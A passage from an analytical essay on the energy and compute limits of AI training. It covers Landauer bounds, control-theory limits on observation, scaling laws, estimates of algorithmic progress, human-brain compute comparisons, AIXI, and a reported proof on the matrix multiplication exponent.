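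Training means holding both the input and the desired output in place, which stretches the springs, and letting the weights adjust until the tension falls. Thermal noise also shakes the weights, so the drop in energy must be large enough to stand out from this noise. Tkachenko estimates the minimum energy at a few kT per weight for all of training. For 671 billion weights, that is on the order of 10^−8 joules. In this sense, the unavoidable energy use comes from memory rather than arithmetic.

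That figure is only the threshold below which nothing is learned. In Tkachenko's simulation of a network with 1,510 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits, high accuracy required far more energy than the threshold, and halving the remaining gap in accuracy took about twice as much energy. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to hold the weights in place after training, and the simulated network has no attention layers, which language models need. A digital model also has the advantage that anyone can copy it using almost no energy.

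D'Ambrosia and colleagues reach a different conclusion about what the energy is used for, because they assume a digital computer that loads its data and then erases them. They study the simplest possible learner, which fits the slope of a line through n data points. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 × (n × h − H(slope)), where h and H(slope) are the entropies, in bits, of one data point and of the fitted slope. With a million points of 40 bits each, the computer erases about 40 million bits and keeps a slope of at most 32 bits. Stochastic gradient descent has nearly the same minimum if it uses each point once.

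Cleaner data reduce the energy needed, since a less noisy point is more predictable and has less entropy. Beyond a certain amount of data, the gain in accuracy may not be worth the energy, because the noise leaves an error that more data can't remove. But the minimum energy depends on discarding the data and intermediate results, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible versions of both methods exist.

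### Watts per intelligence

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a minimum for the energy that intelligence requires. The paper defines intelligence I as a weighted sum of scores on a list of tasks, and assumes that I ≤ αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. By Landauer's principle, the energy used is at least N × kT ln 2, so it is at least (I/α) × kT ln 2.

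The formula depends on the assumption of a fixed α. Perrier defends this assumption by arguing that planning requires a system to irreversibly merge possible histories and overwrite its memory. But Bennett's method can make any program reversible, including one that plans. The reversible version gives the same answers and earns the same scores while erasing almost nothing, so no fixed α works for all machines. The assumption may hold for ordinary computers, but nobody has measured α, and the formula can't be evaluated without it. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the approach applies.

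Another theorem puts an upper limit on intelligence per watt. The limit adds a quantity in bits per second to one in bits, and it contains neither temperature nor energy. The two sides therefore have different units, so the inequality can't be used as it stands.

The main claim of *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) is that a machine that solves a class of problems Γ times faster than a baseline must contain at least about log2 Γ bits of information about that class. Its example is a logic problem with 100 unknowns, whose 1,024 solutions form a regular pattern. Testing all 2^100 assignments would take about 4 × 10^18 joules on hardware that Perrier assumes to use a billion times the energy of Landauer's limit. A machine that stores a description of the pattern, about 1,100 bits long, only has to go through the 1,024 solutions, which takes 3 × 10^−9 joules.

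The proof assumes a baseline like Levin's universal search, whose running time doubles with every bit of the program it has to find. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, but it fails if the baseline is exhaustive search, which the example uses. For 10,000 linear equations in 10,000 unknown bits, exhaustive search faces 2^10,000 assignments, while Gaussian elimination takes about 10^12 steps, or 2^40. The speed-up is therefore about 2^9,960, but a program for elimination takes only a few thousand bits. It can be this short because the equations contain the rest of the information needed to solve them.

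Perrier also claims that if the training data lack some of this information, the machine has to supply it by erasing bits, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. In the example, five sample solutions leave about 600 bits of the pattern unknown, and Perrier puts the energy needed to supply them at about 2 × 10^−9 joules. But erasing bits can't reveal the missing part of a pattern. A deterministic process ends with no more information about the pattern than its data and instructions contained, and random guessing would get all 600 missing bits right with a probability of about 2^−600. The inequality is correct, but the minimum energy it gives is almost always zero.

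### How much an observation can achieve

An agent also gathers information while it acts, and it has to store its observations and eventually erase them. *The demon is in the details* reports that Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda found a minimum for the total energy needed to make a measurement and erase the record, although neither step has a minimum of its own.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what the observations can achieve. They treat control as reducing the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state. A blind controller acts without observing the system, while a feedback controller observes it first. Their theorem is

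ΔH_feedback ≤ ΔH_blind + I,

where ΔH_feedback is the entropy that the feedback controller removes, ΔH_blind is the most that any blind controller can remove, and I is the number of bits the feedback controller observes. Each observed bit therefore removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce its entropy, because the switch remains equally likely to be up or down either way. By looking first and flipping the switch only if it is up, the controller can ensure it ends up down, so observing one bit lets the controller remove one bit of entropy.

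The proof compares feedback controllers with blind ones. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, point out that once a feedback controller has chosen an action, it acts like a blind controller facing only the states that lead to that choice. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I bits, and the action can then remove at most ΔH_blind more.

In a chaotic system, the theorem gives a minimum rate of observation. If every action lets the uncertainty double at each step, a blind controller loses at least one bit per step. A feedback controller must then observe at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

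The theorem holds only if ΔH_blind is the maximum over all starting conditions. Suppose a lock has a five-bit code. Entering the right code resets it to 00000, and entering a wrong one scrambles it. If the code is equally likely to be any of 16 possibilities, a controller that observes four bits always succeeds and removes all four bits of uncertainty. A blind controller usually guesses wrong and raises the uncertainty by 0.98 bits, so from this starting point the two controllers differ by 4.98 bits, even though only four were observed. The theorem still holds because ΔH_blind is zero, the value for a blind controller that starts with a code that is already certain.

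John Wentworth asked a similar question about optimization power, namely whether observing k more bits can let a system gain more than k bits of optimization. He measured optimization as the number of bits someone could learn about a system's randomly chosen goal from the outcome. By this measure, the gain can be far more than k bits. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Without the password, the system can transmit only about a billionth of a bit on average, but after observing the 50 bits, it can transmit a million.

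Observing a single bit can let a system transmit many more bits. Suppose a message of a million bits gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden bit. A system that can't see the hidden bit gets half its messages through, for an average of about 500,000 bits per message. A system that can see it sets the last bit to match and transmits the other 999,999 bits every time.

These examples are consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because its blind controller may start from the most favorable conditions. If the password is always the same, a blind controller that happens to send it can clear a million-bit memory. ΔH_blind is then already a million bits, and the theorem allows a controller that observes the password to remove up to 1,000,050 bits. Observing the password only lets the controller use capacity that the channel already had.

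The theorem limits how much entropy each observed bit can remove, but not how many trials it can save, which matters more for search. Guessing a 50-bit password takes about 560 trillion attempts on average, and observing the password makes them all unnecessary.

### How far current chips are from the limit

Tkachenko compares current hardware with the theoretical minimums, to the nearest order of magnitude:

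| Joules per token | Current hardware | Landauer minimum, 16 bits per operation | Physical network, fastest useful speed | Physical network, slow limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 65 billion weights | 1 | 10^−8 | 10^−14 | 0 |
| Training a model with 671 billion weights | 0.1 | 10^−8 | 10^−14 | 10^−22 |

Digital chips therefore use about ten million times Landauer's minimum energy in training. Perrier's factor of a billion looks too high, because it would make a single bit operation take 2.9 × 10^−12 joules, about six times the energy of an entire 16-bit FLOP by Tkachenko's figure for training.

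Ordinary digital chips could not close the whole gap, because the minimum counts only each operation's inputs and outputs. In one common 16-bit format, multiplying two numbers starts with 121 AND gates. If each gate erases its inputs, this step alone loses about 140 bits. Reliable operation raises the minimum further. Thermal noise flips a bit held by an energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), so keeping errors to about one in 10^27 operations takes an E of 62 kT. That is about 90 times Landauer's minimum, and ordinary circuits lose this energy each time they switch. Real chips also use a lot of energy to move data between memory and processor.

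Chips that use thermal noise instead of suppressing it may get closer to their own energy limits. Tkachenko cites a design for a probabilistic chip that would use about 2 × 10^−15 joules per update, roughly 50,000 times the minimum for a physical network. In a complete machine, data conversion, control and error correction would use additional energy.

So the laws of physics allow large gains in hardware efficiency, separate from any gains in software. The benefit of those hardware gains depends on the search method. A ten-million-fold improvement would allow ten million times as much training for the same energy, but it would add only about 23 bits to the target that a blind search could reach.

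## Capability per unit of training compute

Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the compute needed to train a system to a given level of capability. Researchers have curves fitted to past training runs, measurements of how fast the compute needed has fallen, and examples of systems that reached a given level with a roughly known amount of compute. These describe particular methods or show that some amount is enough, so they aren't lower bounds.

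### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average cross-entropy per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

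Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more weights and more tokens. These are the choices that minimize the formula:

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 5 billion | 320 billion | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.80 | 0.11 |
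| 10^28 | 2.6 trillion | 630 trillion | 1.74 | 0.05 |

A hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss above E, but E itself is an extrapolation. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper, and got E = 1.82. Under the first fit, 10^26 FLOP is enough to reach a loss of 1.80, but that is below the new value of E, so under the second fit no amount of compute would reach it.

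Both fits also describe only transformers trained on internet text by gradient descent. Other methods can do better than the fitted curves, and so can better choices within this family. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling law that recommended larger models and less data. Hoffmann's team kept the same kind of network but used smaller models and more data, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more at the scale of today's largest runs.

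Loss is also different from capability. In 2023, Epoch AI's Direct Approach tried to connect the two by estimating how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from an expert's. Each token gives an ideal judge L − E units of evidence on average, so a model with a lower loss can write longer texts without being detected. Epoch assumes, as its middle values, that a model could transform science if human judges needed about 21,000 tokens to detect it, and that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as ideal ones. If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the loss must then be within 0.012 of E. Reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10^32 FLOP by Hoffmann's formula.

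Epoch calls the result a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating experts this closely. It therefore moved its estimates toward 10^25 FLOP, so that an estimate of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The bound has proved loose for at least some kinds of scientific work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several results that models trained with far less compute have since produced, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up.

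### How fast the requirement has fallen

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given score took 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 the next, progress was tenfold. The standard estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year, which halves the compute needed every eight months. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pretraining.

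Newer estimates are often higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, it selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

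Such lines often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. An Epoch AI overview of these estimates puts them at about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

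Part of the apparent fall in required compute comes from not counting all of it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute that had gone into training the teacher. Because the teacher had to be trained first, the total compute went up. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but not the compute needed to reach that level for the first time.

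Better data has a similar effect. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, as companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered, synthetic and expert-written text. Some of the search then happens outside the training run, as it does with worked solutions to parity problems.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the switch to well-tuned transformers, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5, and better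 data 8. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. Even the full 600-fold reduction is hard to reconcile with tenfold progress every year, at least at this small scale.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The rate also depends on the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. At 10^15 FLOP, a transformer reached the same loss as an LSTM with about 6 times less compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the factor was 26. The two scaling curves have different slopes, so the advantage grows with compute even without new algorithms.

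Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate by Gundlach's team that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Those gains equal about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the standard estimate, and 1.9-fold a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

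These figures involve a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17. Nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a modern language model, so the larger figure compares real models with a hypothetical one. It is also uncertain how much of the gain depends on scale. Gundlach's team counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Later studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for larger runs and found that it keeps growing.

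Improvements that work at every scale seem to give small gains. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, described in Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, three such improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold for advances that need scale. One of the three, FlashAttention, mainly reduces the movement of data between memory and processor, so the saving in arithmetic was probably less than 3.5-fold. Gains from separate improvements also overlap. In Gundlach's tests, the changes that separate an early transformer from a modern one gave only a 1.3-fold gain together, although multiplying their individual gains predicts 3.5-fold.

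Forethought points out that scale dependence can support a forecast of either slower or faster progress. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slow progress if compute stops growing. But larger training runs may make some algorithms worthwhile that are useless today, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to how many such algorithms exist.

### Human learning as an existence proof

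Each successful training run sets an upper bound on the minimum compute needed to reach that level of capability. For example, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama run therefore used well over the minimum compute needed for a model of that quality.

The human brain gives a similar upper limit on the compute needed for human abilities. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, then 30 years of life (about 10^9 seconds) take about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4.

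The figure for the brain's computing speed is very uncertain, because brains don't carry out floating-point operations. It is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, given the right program. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered values from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime. This ceiling is for a computer running the right program, which nobody has written.

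People also disagree about whether to count evolution as training compute. A newborn's brain is far from a random network, and evolution's search for its design took about 10^41 FLOP by the evolution anchor's estimate. One argument for leaving this out is that the genome can hold only about 6 billion bits, and only some of them concern the brain. But finding a short description can take an enormous search, so the genome's size alone isn't enough reason to leave evolution out.

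Capability per unit of training compute depends on which computation is counted. The usual figure for GPT-4 covers its final training run but not the decades of experiments that led to its design. Comparing that run with one human lifetime leaves out the computation used to find both designs. A total for the computation needed to find a capable agent from nothing would have to include evolution for humans and the history of AI research for GPT-4.

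A lower bound also has to limit what the starting design may contain, since a developer who starts with the finished weights needs no training. The human example therefore shows that some starting design allows learning with roughly 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't show how much compute it takes to find such a design.

### Estimates of the room left in software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, uses the human figure to estimate how much further software could improve. Its estimate is about 12 orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time.

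| Step | Compute for GPT-6's capability | Total saving, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 as projected | 10^29 FLOP | 0 |
| Learning as efficiently as a human | 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| Better data and algorithms than the brain's | 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP | 9 to 15 |
| Midpoint | 10^17 FLOP | 12 |

The figure of 10^29 FLOP rests on the assumption that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Genewein and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run in late 2026 would use less than 10^28 FLOP, which narrows the gap by more than one order of magnitude.

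Forethought assumes that each GPT-6 computation is as useful as a human one, so that the whole difference between 10^29 and 10^24 is inefficiency. If GPT-6 is more capable than a person, some of the extra compute produced extra capability, so there is less room for efficiency gains; if it is less capable, there is more. Using Carlsmith's range for the brain, this step gives 3 to 7 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the total becomes 7 to 17 instead of 9 to 15.

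The estimate of a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude rests mostly on judgment. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that their learning material could be much better, and that brains must satisfy biological constraints. It also cites the large differences in ability between people. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, since the best scientists evidently have brains of about the same size as everyone else's, but they don't show whether the possible gain is a factor of ten or ten billion. Forethought adds that evolution is a blind search, but an inefficient search can still find an efficient design. If gains from better data and better algorithms overlap, as the improvements to transformers did, adding their orders of magnitude overstates the total.

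At the midpoint of 10^17 FLOP, an H100 chip, which performs up to about 10^15 FLOP per second, could train a GPT-6 in under two minutes. Ordinary training could not do this, because the model has to store what it knows. Suppose a model must hold 14 billion bits of facts, the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li consider enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks. At 4 bits per weight it needs at least 3.5 billion weights, and at 17 bits per token it needs at least 820 million tokens. If every token passes through every weight, training takes at least 6 × 3.5 billion × 820 million FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10^19, which is 170 times the midpoint. This bound doesn't apply to a model that looks facts up or uses only a few weights for each token, so reaching 10^17 FLOP would take a different kind of training.

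A poll of Epoch's staff produced a lower estimate than Forethought's. Epoch used the poll to set a cap on all future algorithmic progress in its 2023 forecasting model. The cap's distribution has a median of about 5 orders of magnitude beyond 2023 and an 80% interval from about 2 to 12, which puts Forethought's estimate at the top of the interval. Progress of 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years at threefold a year, or 12 years at tenfold a year.

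### The theoretical limit of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, study the limits theoretically. They use as their reference point AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes, and plans accordingly. No agent earns a higher average reward across these environments when they are weighted in this way.

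AIXI sets an upper limit on what any agent can achieve with a given amount of experience. Its prediction method makes the fewest errors on average, so it is a benchmark for how little data a general learner can need. It can't be a benchmark for compute, because no computer can run it. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady improvements in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider these versions mainly of theoretical interest.

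They also list limits from physics, logic and complexity theory. For example, real-world experiments take time however fast the computer is. They caution that complexity bounds are often for the worst case, and they think the listed limits don't make it easy to predict whether a particular achievement, such as curing aging, is possible.

Brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Genewein and colleagues therefore credit progress to more efficient search, which uses better inductive biases, rules of thumb that shrink the search space, and learned estimates of how good a position is. They conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and rounding down.

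### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematicians have proved bounds on the computation needed for some of the operations that training uses. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n^3 multiplications, because each of the n^2 entries in the result is a sum of n products. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest exponent that methods can approach is called ω. It must be at least 2, since there are n^2 entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to equal 2.

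On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, even when additions are not counted. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n^2, such as 2.5n^2. OpenAI had published a matching upper bound in October, and several mathematicians then proved it independently. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes a method that achieves it.

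The proof of the lower bound works by contradiction. It uses networks of small components, each reading at most three bits, that test whether all the words in a list are different. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The exponent is proved in Lean for programs that add, subtract and multiply. On December 5, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported rebuilding the Lean proof and confirming it with two separate checkers.

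For n = 10,000, the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications and the theorem requires at least 500 million. The rule of 6 × N × D assumes the ordinary method, so it is not a minimum even for a fixed network and fixed data. When 10,000 tokens pass through a layer of that size, the theorem allows up to 2,000 times fewer multiplications. Chips are unlikely to get much of this saving. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the methods with the best exponents at the time beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices.

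A network can also use fewer multiplications than the theorem's minimum, because the theorem covers only exact products of arbitrary matrices. Training tolerates rounding errors, and designers can choose matrices with a convenient structure. If each output of the layer depended on only four inputs, 10,000 tokens would take 400 million multiplications, which is below the minimum. Such a layer can compute fewer functions, but it may be enough for the task.

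Training compute depends mainly on how many matrix multiplications a learner performs and how large the matrices are. A method that reached the same capability with the same data and a thousandth of the weights would need about a thousandth of the compute, and the matrix multiplication exponent ω would still be 9/4.
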